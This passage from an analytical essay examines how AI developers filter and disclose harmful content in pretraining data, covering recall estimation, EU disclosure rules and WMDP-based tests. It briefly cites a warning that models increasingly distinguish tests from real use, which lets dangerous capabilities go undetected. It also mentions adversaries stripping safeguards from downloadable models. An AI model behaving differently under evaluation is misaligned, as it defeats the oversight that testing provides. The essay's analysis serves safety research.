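| Document seeding | Starts from pages that people recommended, such as popular links on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Keeps pages that resemble a reference set | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Gemma, Dolma |
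| Rules | Uses word lists or other simple tests | C4, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Removes listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose sites or label text | Bloom, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Refers to its own rules on harmful content | Gemini, Llama 3 |
| None mentioned | | Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral |

The last group is the largest, with ten models. Two of them, Alpaca and Zephyr, are further-trained versions of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter. A developer that doesn't mention a filter may still have used one. The survey's entry for Claude, for example, is based on a 2023 document, and Anthropic published its comparison of six ways to find weapons knowledge in 2025.

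Several of the eight strategies remove little harmful text. Quality filters, for example, kept most of the toxic sentences in the survey's experiment. "Safety policy" isn't a method. Google wrote that it filters Gemini's data "based on our policies", without explaining what it looks for or how.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe how developers' practices have changed. The makers of early models such as BERT paid no attention to harmful text. After a widely read 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, some developers documented their filters in detail and released their data. Most have since stopped releasing either code or filtered text, with a few exceptions such as Dolma, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Developers still fill in the standard forms for describing a model or dataset, but in very general terms.

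The survey's example is Google's 2024 report on Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Google writes that it filters the data "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", using simple rules and classifiers. Utterances are the finished model's output, so this stated aim doesn't identify the text that Google removed.

The survey supports this trend with examples but gives no yearly counts of open and closed reports. The periods also overlap, since Raffel and colleagues described C4's rules in 2019. Still, the newer documents fit the trend.

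### Recent model documents

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025. According to the card's one sentence on the filter, OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which the gpt-oss card cites, gives slightly more detail. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used its Moderation API (a service that detects harmful content) and other classifiers to remove child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and weapons information. Neither card gives a threshold, a removal rate or a test result. The knowledge in gpt-oss extends to June 2024, eight months later than GPT-4o's training data, so OpenAI also applied the reused filter to newer text.

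Another OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that the company roughly halved "several" biology datasets. This step reduces useful and dangerous biology alike, unlike a hazard filter. Someone who read only the model card might attribute any gap in the model's knowledge of biology to the filter, though the smaller datasets could also explain it.

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI says it puts more effort into later stages of development because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", and it treats the filter as an additional layer of protection. That is a fair reason to describe the filter briefly when a model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can monitor its use. The reason applies less well to gpt-oss, which people can download. Adversaries could disable some of that model's safety behaviour, a possibility OpenAI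 examines in its paper on worst-case risks, so the knowledge left out in pretraining matters more.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data but gives no other indication of how much text Google removed. Just above this phrase, the report lists six kinds of content that the finished models should not produce, including hate speech, sexually explicit material and bad medical advice. Readers could mistake this for a list of what the filter removes.

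In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports using several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't state their purpose. A classifier could select for language, quality, toxicity or weapons knowledge, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic applied the hazard filter that Chen and colleagues had described ten months earlier.

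The companies have also begun to publish summaries of their training data under European law. Anthropic reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it removes illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists measures that "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares digital fingerprints of files with those of known illegal files. The phrase "may include" does not confirm that OpenAI used any particular measure.

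Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam, a downloadable model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection AI writes that it removed adult content and sensitive personal data from the corpus. The report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work and describes no filter for weapons knowledge.

The table compares these documents with three discussed in earlier sections. A dash means the document doesn't give that item for its filter against harmful or unwanted content.

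| Document | Stated aim | Method | Threshold | Removal rate | Error rates | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, 2024 | Child abuse material, hate, violence, weapons information | Classifiers | – | – | – | No |
| Google, Gemma 3, March 2025 | Fewer harmful outputs | – | – | – | – | No |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | GPT-4o's filters | – | – | – | No |
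| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | – | "Classification" | – | – | – | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation, blocking | – | – | – | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Illegal content | Four possible measures | – | – | – | No |
| Reflection AI, Beam, November 2026 | Adult content, personal data | "Automated filtering" | – | – | – | No |
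| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | Weapons knowledge | Classifier | 0.939 | – | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents | No |
| *Dolma*, 2024 | Toxic and obscene sentences | Two classifiers | 0.4 | 5.5% to 7.3% | Outsiders can measure them | Yes |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | Spam and adult sites | Address blocklist | Any listed site | 0.9% | Outsiders can measure them | Yes |

The seven model documents at the top of the table give at most an aim and a method, the two weakest items on the list in the opening section. The table's only error rate comes from a research paper, for a filter that Anthropic's later documents don't mention.

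### Measuring quality but not harm

Reflection AI knows how to evaluate a filter, because it evaluated its quality filtering. It started with 245 billion web pages and reports how much text each later step removed. For ordinary English pages, removing near-duplicates cut 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, simple rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion.

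The company also tested the classifier on a sample of ordinary web pages that a language model had labelled as worth keeping or not. Given one page of each kind, it scored the page labelled worth keeping higher 94.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 59.5% for DCLM's. A smaller, deliberately difficult test set included well-written pages on taboo subjects, presumably to check that the classifier wouldn't reject good prose because of its topic. The report contains no comparable test of the adult-content filter.

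Developers have a reason to evaluate quality filters more carefully than filters for harmful content. A better quality filter saves them money on computation, while measuring how much pornography a filter missed brings no comparable saving. Reflection AI estimates that a model trained with DCLM's classifier would need about 1.35 times as much computation as one trained with a better filter to predict ordinary web text equally well.

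Reflection AI also filtered science, mathematics and code separately to keep technical writing. It found that a common set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in its final web datasets for these subjects. Text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics makes up almost a quarter of Beam's training tokens, and the model was trained on this text about twice on average. The company does not say how much of the technical text was hazardous.

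Dodge and colleagues advise developers to document a corpus's sources, contents and exclusions, and to give outsiders a place to report problems. Developers follow this advice to different degrees. The Allen Institute for AI comes closest with Dolma and Olmo 3, because it released both text and code, and outsiders can compare the result with Common Crawl. O'Brien and colleagues follow part of the advice, reporting removal rates but withholding most of the removed text.

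Beam's report covers exclusions for quality in detail but barely covers exclusions for harm. The large closed developers disclose little even about their sources, although disclosing sources is the easiest part of the advice to follow. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra, but for the sites it crawled itself, it lists only types, such as "legal and government resources". Anthropic says its crawled sites include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

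### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

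Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Only section 3.2 covers harmful text. It requires a "general description" of measures to avoid or remove illegal content, with blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers given as examples. OpenAI includes keyword rules and model-based classifiers in its answer for GPT-6 Astra but adds little detail about either.

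This question doesn't cover most dangerous knowledge. The Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. Some weapons instructions might count as terrorist content, but an ordinary virology paper is legal. A developer could answer the question fully without mentioning a hazard filter. The Commission also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, which includes most quality filtering.

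Readers can't work out a removal rate from the rest of the form either, because developers give the size of their text data only after processing, and only as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion" tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these ranges. The organisation had proposed its own version of the form and wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

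An optional field at the end lets developers add anything else about how they processed the data. OpenAI and Anthropic each entered "not applicable" or its abbreviation.

The Commission explains in the notice that it made these choices to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". But it also hopes that the summaries will help researchers assess the risks and harms associated with training data, and researchers can't use answers this general to assess the content that remains after filtering. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this kind of problem a "specification gap", meaning that the wording of a disclosure rule doesn't achieve the rule's purpose.

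Developers were slow to publish these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five was a Microsoft file for the model Phi-4 that resembled the summary form but did not claim to be a summary. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

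In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) still reported no summaries from the leading developers. Enforcement, or the prospect of it, seems to have led to more being published. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, listed 80 summaries in its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The tracker also listed 46 models, including gpt-oss, that appeared to need a summary but had none.

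The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their legal rights. These are some of its grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
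| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The ranking is useful for copyright holders, but it is not a good way to compare filters. Blankvoort and colleagues scored each summary on 242 points. Only 17 of these concern data processing, and they cover copyright measures as well as illegal content. The points follow the Commission's questions, so Apertus's score of 100% for transparency on data processing shows that its makers answered those questions well. A developer with a very poor filter could get the same score by describing it clearly.

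Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, says the code's vague wording on training data means developers need to provide only a brief narrative of their sources. The AI Act requires other documentation, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that most of it stays confidential, so regulators may know more about some filters than the public does.

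California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must include whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and what they intended to achieve by doing so. Neither the California law nor the Commission's form requires an error rate or an estimate of how much harmful text remains, and Bruegel's account of the code doesn't indicate that the code requires either.

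Legislators can't assume that filters work as intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls filtering "deceptively difficult", partly because of filtering errors, cost, damage to dataset quality and the number of languages on the web. Whether a text is harmful also depends on its context. Legislators can't count on tests of the finished model to reveal every failure either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

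### The case for withholding details

Some secrecy about hazard filters is sensible. Anyone with a classifier that recognises dangerous documents can find them by running it on Common Crawl and reading the highest-scoring pages. A list of technical terms would help with the same search, though less precisely, and publishing the removed documents would make the search unnecessary. Someone who wanted to plant harmful text in a future corpus could also keep rewording the text and testing it on a published classifier until it passed.

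Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold details of their filters. Reflection AI's estimate of how much computation its quality classifier saves shows how valuable good data selection can be, and competitors could copy a method that was published in full. Open Future (2024) accepts that developers can't share all training data openly, but argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want.

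Error rates are a good test of that argument because developers can publish them without revealing a list, a classifier or any removed documents. Chen and colleagues reported test scores for six ways of finding weapons knowledge and released none of the harmful text. Reflection AI published detailed results for its quality classifier, the filter with the most commercial value, but kept the classifier private. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason for not publishing similar results for a pornography filter.

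Very detailed error rates could still help an attacker. If a developer reported that its filter caught nearly all text on one class of weapon but little on another, an attacker would know which one to ask the model about. A single recall figure for each broad category would reveal much less. It would confirm only what any competent attacker already assumes, that some dangerous text got through.

Liability may deter developers from publishing filter error rates more than concerns about misuse or competition do. A developer that reports 98% recall for child sexual abuse material admits that the other 2% is still in its corpus, while one that mentions only "protective measures" admits nothing. LAION withdrew its public image dataset after an outsider found illegal images in it, and a company that keeps its data private avoids such an audit. Legislators could reduce the legal risk for developers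 who measure and report their errors in good faith, though this protection would be hard to justify to victims if it also excused careless filtering.

Some developers may not have the figures, since estimating recall takes so much labelling. But doing so would benefit the developers themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer may not discover a filter's failure until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Checking a sample of the filtered corpus beforehand would cost far less.

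Readers would have to take even a published recall figure on trust, because a developer could choose an easy test set or define the target narrowly. Outsiders can check such a figure for Dolma, but not for a private corpus. The AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether specific content was in the training data. An independent evaluator with confidential access could instead label a random sample of documents the filter kept and publish only the totals.

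## What a description implies about the amount of content missed

To calculate how many harmful documents a filter missed, a reader who has only its description needs to know how many targeted documents it removed and its recall. An evaluator with access to the corpus could instead label a sample of the kept documents and count the harmful ones.

Suppose a filter removed *T* targeted documents at recall *r*. Recall is the share of all targeted documents that the filter removed, so the unfiltered corpus contained *T*/*r* of them. The number missed is the difference:

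missed = *T*/*r* − *T* = *T*(1/*r* − 1)

In the invented corpus from the opening section, the filter removed 15 targeted documents at a recall of 75%. The formula gives 15 × (1/0.75 − 1) = 5 missed documents, which matches the table.

A filter's stated aim doesn't give *T* or *r*. Its removal rate sets an upper limit on *T*, because the filter can't remove more targeted documents than it removes in total. *T* may be lower than this limit, since some of the removed documents may have been harmless. The removal rate alone gives no information about *r*.

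O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus to remove biological weapons knowledge. Their main training text had 409,935,485 documents, and their least strict filter removed 0.94% of them, or about 3.85 million. The precision and recall values in this table are assumptions chosen only for illustration.

| Assumed share of removed documents that were targeted | Missed at 98% recall | Missed at 80% recall | Missed at 50% recall |
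|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79,000 | 963,000 | 3.85 million |
| 50% | 39,000 | 482,000 | 1.93 million |
| 10% | 7,900 | 96,000 | 385,000 |

All nine results are compatible with the same aim and removal rate, yet the largest is almost 500 times the smallest. The numbers in the bottom row are low because the corpus had less targeted text to begin with, not because the filter was better. At the same recall, removing fewer targeted documents means the corpus contained fewer of them.

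A small error in a high recall figure can also greatly change the estimate of missed documents. For the same *T*, a filter with 96% recall misses about twice as many documents as one with 98%.

### How many removed documents were targeted

A developer can estimate *T* by checking a sample of the documents the filter flagged, and the estimate can be far lower than the number flagged. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the safety classifier SafeLM on part of the training data for Olmo 3. SafeLM scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The team treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful, and these made up 4.7% of the total.

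The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that SafeLM had scored 5, Claude scored only 2.7% a 5 and 61% a 0 or 1. Of the sampled documents that SafeLM had scored 3, Claude scored only 15% a 3 or higher. Typical false positives included domain registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code.

Together, these figures imply that Claude would have judged at least three-fifths of the flagged documents not harmful. Claude makes mistakes too, but the gap is large. A developer who discarded everything SafeLM flagged could truthfully report that its harm filter had a removal rate of 4.7%. A reader who took that as the amount of harmful text removed would overestimate the amount by a factor of at least 2.5.

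Minder and colleagues point out that their audit doesn't measure how many harmful documents scored below 3, since both samples came from the flagged text. Low precision doesn't imply high recall, even though developers often accept low precision to improve recall. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports that its keyword filter for text about AI favours recall over precision and flags 9.30% of the pretraining data. This means the developers tried harder to avoid missing text about AI than to avoid flagging other text. But a word list can flag a tenth of a corpus and still miss every page that discusses the subject in other words.

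Both numbers are known for one filter of online comments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. To show why, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites that human annotators had already labeled.

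The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic, for a precision of 58%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was 33%, so it missed about 67,000 toxic comments, or two for every one it caught.

O'Brien and colleagues' list of biology terms also had a precision of 58% on one of their test sets, but its recall was 98%. At that recall, a filter misses one targeted document for every 49 targeted documents it removes. A reader therefore can't tell from precision alone which of these situations a corpus is in.

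### Where the 98% comes from

The 98% recall is the best published figure for any hazard filter discussed so far, but it applies only to the list of terms. The filter that removed 0.94% of the corpus also used a classifier, which checked the documents that the list had flagged and put most of them back. This second stage can lower recall but cannot raise it. If the list caught 98% of the targeted documents and the classifier recognised 90% of those, the combined recall would be 88%. The 79,000 in the table is therefore close to a best case.

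O'Brien and colleagues measured the list's recall on 10,809 targeted documents from three sources:

| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| Papers related to the WMDP biology questions | 2,444 |
| Rewrites of those papers as lectures, articles and exams | 7,338 |
| Web pages that a language model had labelled as targeted | 1,027 |

Papers and rewrites make up more than 90% of the set. The team took the list's terms from other papers in the same collection, so the test shows that the list matches new papers on the same subjects. This is useful because much of the relevant knowledge appears in papers. But scientists use technical vocabulary throughout a paper, while someone on a forum may describe the same technique in everyday words and never use two listed terms.

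The team chose the 1,027 web pages from pages that the list had already flagged, so the list was certain to catch them all and the sample can't be used to check for this problem.

The published figures confirm this. Without the web pages, recall was 98.02% of 9,782 documents, so the list missed about 194. Adding 1,027 pages that it couldn't miss leaves 194 misses among 10,809 documents, which gives the 98.21% recall that the team reports for the larger set. The small rise comes entirely from how the team chose the pages, so it isn't evidence that the list finds targeted text on the ordinary web.

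The choice made sense for the team's main purpose, which was to train and test the classifier, because the classifier is only run on pages that the list has flagged. But those pages can't be used to measure how much the list misses.

The list's precision on the test set, 44% with the web pages included, doesn't carry over to the corpus either. Together with the recall, it implies that the list flagged about 69% of the untargeted test documents, although it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the corpus. About a third of the untargeted test documents were web pages that the list had already flagged, and many of the others were general biology papers, which share much of their vocabulary with the targeted ones.

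The labelled web pages allow a better estimate of precision. The language model put about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged pages in the targeted class. If those pages were typical, the list removed about 3.9 million targeted documents among the 34.5 million it flagged. That estimate is probably too high, because the model was instructed to include borderline cases, but it is a usable value for *T*.

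There is no similar estimate for *r*. Estimating it would require labels for some of the 375 million documents that the list did not flag. O'Brien and colleagues write that they did not measure their filters' performance on the actual training data because labelling so much text is difficult. They instead infer that recall was high enough from the trained models' low scores on WMDP.

### A high test score and a filter that failed

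The two-stage filter that Chen and colleagues tried at Anthropic shows the risk of relying on a test set that doesn't resemble the corpus. Its second stage, the prompted classifier, had the best F1 score on synthetic documents (0.96, against 0.94 for the fine-tuned first stage), but the filter did not lower the trained model's score on weapons questions.

Even if the test documents had been typical, F1 would not have determined the recall. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, and it then equals F1/(2 − F1). Recall could therefore be anywhere from 92% to 100% for a score of 0.96, and from 89% to 100% for 0.94. A filter with a score of 0.94 could have missed anywhere from zero to 128 targeted documents for every 1,000 documents it removed. Because the two ranges overlap, the classifier with the lower F1 score may have had the higher recall.

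The two-stage design may have increased the amount of harmful text missed. If the prompted classifier looked only at documents that the first classifier had flagged, it could mistakenly return harmful text to the corpus but couldn't catch any that the first had missed. But missed text can't explain the whole result. Even a filter that missed everything would only have left the score unchanged, and the model trained on filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. That difference may be chance, since Chen and colleagues report margins of 0.4 percentage points on their main scores.

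They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. This suggests that the filter is precise, but the samples could not have included harmful documents the classifier missed.

If Anthropic had published only the F1 scores, a reader would reasonably have expected the filter with the top-scoring classifier to remove the largest amount of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic trained models on the filtered data, which few outsiders could afford to do, and found that another filter removed more.

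### Documents with a little targeted text

The number of missed documents also depends on how much targeted text a document must contain to be counted. Rathi and Radford's document classifier for filtering medical text flagged 18% of documents and had an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set. But their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, and more than a tenth of the tokens were medical in 37%.

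If every document with a medical token counts as targeted, the document classifier's recall is at most 18/77, or 23%. If only documents whose text is more than a tenth medical count as targeted, recall is at most 49%. At least 72% of the documents left after filtering would contain some medical text.

The lowest figure exaggerates the problem, because a single medical word in a travel article is harmless and the token classifier makes mistakes. The filter also removed a good deal of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical.

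### Sampling the text that the filter kept

The most direct way to put an upper bound on the number of documents a filter missed is to label a random sample of the ones it kept. If the filter should have removed a share *p* of the kept documents, a sample of *n* contains none of these with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A developer who finds none in the sample can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the share is at most about 3/*n*.

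For a sample of 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. O'Brien and colleagues' list left about 375 million documents in the corpus, and 0.03% of those is about 113,000. At one document a minute, one person would need about four working weeks to label the sample. Reducing the limit to 1,000 documents would require labeling 1.1 million and finding nothing, which would take that person more than nine years.

Whether a limit of 113,000 is useful depends on how common the target is. If the list really removed 3.9 million targeted documents, a clean sample would imply a recall of at least 97%. But if a developer cares about a much narrower target, such as working instructions for a weapon, and the list removed only 20,000 such documents, the same clean sample would be compatible with a recall as low as 15%.

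A single recall figure can hide this uncertainty. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes that if a sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the simple estimate of recall is 100%. The simple estimate also tends to be too high in the paper's worked example. A developer who reports recall should therefore give a confidence interval and the sample size.

Developers can estimate the amount of missed content more precisely with the same number of labels by using a classifier to choose which documents to label. They sort the kept documents into groups by classifier score and label more from the groups where targeted text is more likely. Then they multiply each group's size by the share of its labeled documents that contain targeted text, and add up the results.

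Wei and colleagues explain that a poor classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still assign the final labels. In their simulation with news comments, the best version saved up to half the labelling that random sampling required. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also recommends oversampling by score to get a narrower interval from the same number of labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tests related designs, including one where an item's chance of selection rises smoothly with its score.

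For example, suppose 100,000 targeted documents remain among the 375 million, and a classifier places 90% of them in the top-scoring 1%. A random sample of 10,000 would contain two or three targeted documents, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 61,000 documents. If the developer instead labelled 5,000 from the top 1% and 5,000 from the rest, the first group would contain about 120 targeted documents, and the standard error would fall to 28,000. Random sampling would need about 46,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

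This method is much less helpful for ruling out targeted text that the classifier doesn't recognise. Even if all 5,000 documents sampled from the low-scoring group were clean, the group could still contain up to 223,000 targeted ones. The classifier used for sampling should also differ from the one used for filtering, because otherwise hazardous documents that the filter missed may get low scores again.

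A language model could do most of the labelling. O'Brien and colleagues used one to label about 75,000 flagged pages, and labelling as many *unflagged* pages should have taken roughly the same computation. If all of those had been clean, the upper limit on missed documents would have been about 15,000, by that model's definition of the target. Wei and colleagues warn that relying only on automatic labels introduces bias, so people would still have to check some of the labels.

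Wei and colleagues report that Facebook, YouTube and Snap already publish the prevalence of prohibited content on their platforms. Facebook expresses it as a rate, such as 2 in 1,000 posts. A model developer could publish the prevalence of harmful content in its filtered corpus in the same way.

### What an aim does tell readers

A filter's stated aim is weak evidence of how much of the targeted content a corpus contains, but it shows that the developer expected to find some. A developer would have little reason to search hundreds of millions of pages for something it believed was absent. Since no filter of this kind catches everything, a reader can be fairly confident that some of the targeted text remains in a large corpus, though the amount is unknown.

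An aim is more informative if the developer also defines the target. Rathi and Radford's definition of medical text includes topics such as symptoms, treatments, virology and immunology, and excludes topics such as psychiatry, public health, epidemiology and pregnancy. Their filter was therefore never meant to remove articles about depression, though a reader might have assumed otherwise from the phrase "medical text". Even perfect recall would leave those articles in the corpus.

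A reader can sometimes combine a removal rate with someone else's estimate of prevalence to put an upper limit on recall. The address filter for Olmo 3, which targets spam and adult sites, removed 0.9% of the pool. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.2% of the Common Crawl pages they sampled were harmful sexual content. If the Olmo 3 pool had the same share, the address filter caught at most about 41% of such pages, and the true figure would be lower because some of the removed sites were spam.

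The calculation is rough because the two pools differ and the prevalence estimate depends on a language model's labels. Later filters for length, repetition and quality may also have removed some of the pages that the address filter missed. Still, the calculation gives an outsider a reason to doubt that an address filter alone removed most of the pornography, and the filter's stated aim could not have provided that reason.

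Released code and data are even more useful, because readers can make their own measurements. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a public web corpus and released their filtering code. A researcher could apply the filter to the same corpus, randomly sample the documents it keeps, and estimate the recall, which the team did not measure. The team withheld the removed documents, but this wouldn't prevent the check, because the documents the filter missed are among those it kept.

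Outsiders can't do this for the leading companies' models, because the companies' documents give at most a filter's aim and method. Readers can learn from such a description one thing the developer was worried about, but they can't put a useful upper limit on how much of it remains.

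## What the trained model's test scores show about missed content

Developers who haven't sampled the text their filter kept can offer indirect evidence that it worked by training a model on the filtered corpus and testing it on hazardous knowledge. If the model does poorly, they argue, the corpus can't have held much of that knowledge, so the filter must have caught enough. O'Brien and colleagues make this argument instead of reporting a recall figure for their corpus. Chen and colleagues used trained models' scores to choose between filters at Anthropic.

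People worry about missed documents because of what a model might learn from them, and testing the model comes closer to measuring that than counting the documents does. But a low score is good evidence only if the test covers the kinds of text the filter was likely to miss, and if the model people will actually use would learn as little from that text.

### The scores

Both teams used questions from WMDP, the public test of proxy knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

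O'Brien and colleagues first made the test harder to pass by guessing. They had found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the 1,273 biology questions, and that three language models shown only the answer options each picked the right one more than half the time. They removed the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, leaving 868.

A second version of the test presents each answer separately, as a continuation of the question. The team calculates how probable the model finds each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the list of options, such as one with "Both A and C" as an answer.

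Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions from WMDP and don't mention removing the guessable ones. Their filter lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a reduction of 33%. To get this figure, they compare the fall with the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The calculation makes sense if a model has either learned an answer or guesses at random. A model that has learned a share *k* of the answers would then score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%, a third fewer. But a reader who sees only "33%" could take it for a fall of 33 percentage points, or for the share of hazardous text that the filter removed. The figure is also imprecise, because Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score, and moving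 the two scores that far in opposite directions can make the reduction as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

This table applies the same calculation to the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* and the one with the strictest filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, all biology questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hardened questions | 42.97% | 35.37% | 42% |
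| O'Brien and colleagues, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 105% |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The reduction with hidden options exceeds 100% because the filtered model scored slightly below chance. The same filter therefore removed either 42% or all of the measurable knowledge, depending on the question format. These percentages are not a fair basis for ranking the two teams' filters, because the questions and models also differed.

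The drops in WMDP score in *Deep Ignorance* are too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen, and O'Brien and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. One was that the filter damaged the model in general, which would also lower its WMDP score, but scores on general tests hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, the model with the strictest filter scored 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model, and scores on three other general tests changed by less than a percentage point.

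The filter might also have removed exam questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other tests. Both gained about two points on the hardened questions, and the gap between them stayed close to ten points.

### What the remaining points mean

On the hardened questions, the model with the strictest filter still scored ten points above random guessing. It may have learned some answers from documents the filter missed. It may also have used general biology or clues in the wording to rule out wrong options.

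The version with hidden options suggests that missed documents aren't the main reason. If the model had learned many of the answers from them, it should have assigned those answers a higher probability even without seeing the options, but it did no better than chance. However, this version is hard even for models that have learned the subject well. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored 72% on the full test and 46% with the options hidden, so a model can have learned a good deal that this format doesn't measure.

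A score at chance level also doesn't rule out some knowledge. With 1,076 questions, a measured score of 24.4% is compatible with a true score of about 27%, which is what a model would get if it had learned 3% of the answers and picked the rest at random.

On the 405 questions that the team dropped, the strict filter lowered the score from 73% to 49%, compared with a fall of less than nine points on the others. Less than a third of the test therefore produced more than half of the fall on the full version. That is odd if the dropped questions only reward test-taking tricks, because choosing the longest answer takes no knowledge of biology. A model probably also needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise which answer sounds right. If so, these scores reflect both knowledge and guesswork, and dropping the questions removes some of each.

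The scores don't show which filter missed more, either. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, using either the list of terms alone or the list followed by the classifier in each of the two training phases. Adding the classifier can't raise recall and probably lowers it. Yet on the hardened questions, the model that used the classifier in both phases scored 35.3%, and the model that used only the list scored 35.4%. All four scored between 34.0% and 36.8%, and with only 868 questions, chance could explain that spread. The test clearly separates filtered models from the unfiltered one, but a developer couldn't use it to distinguish a filter that missed a little from one that missed several times as much.

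### A filter and a test from the same papers

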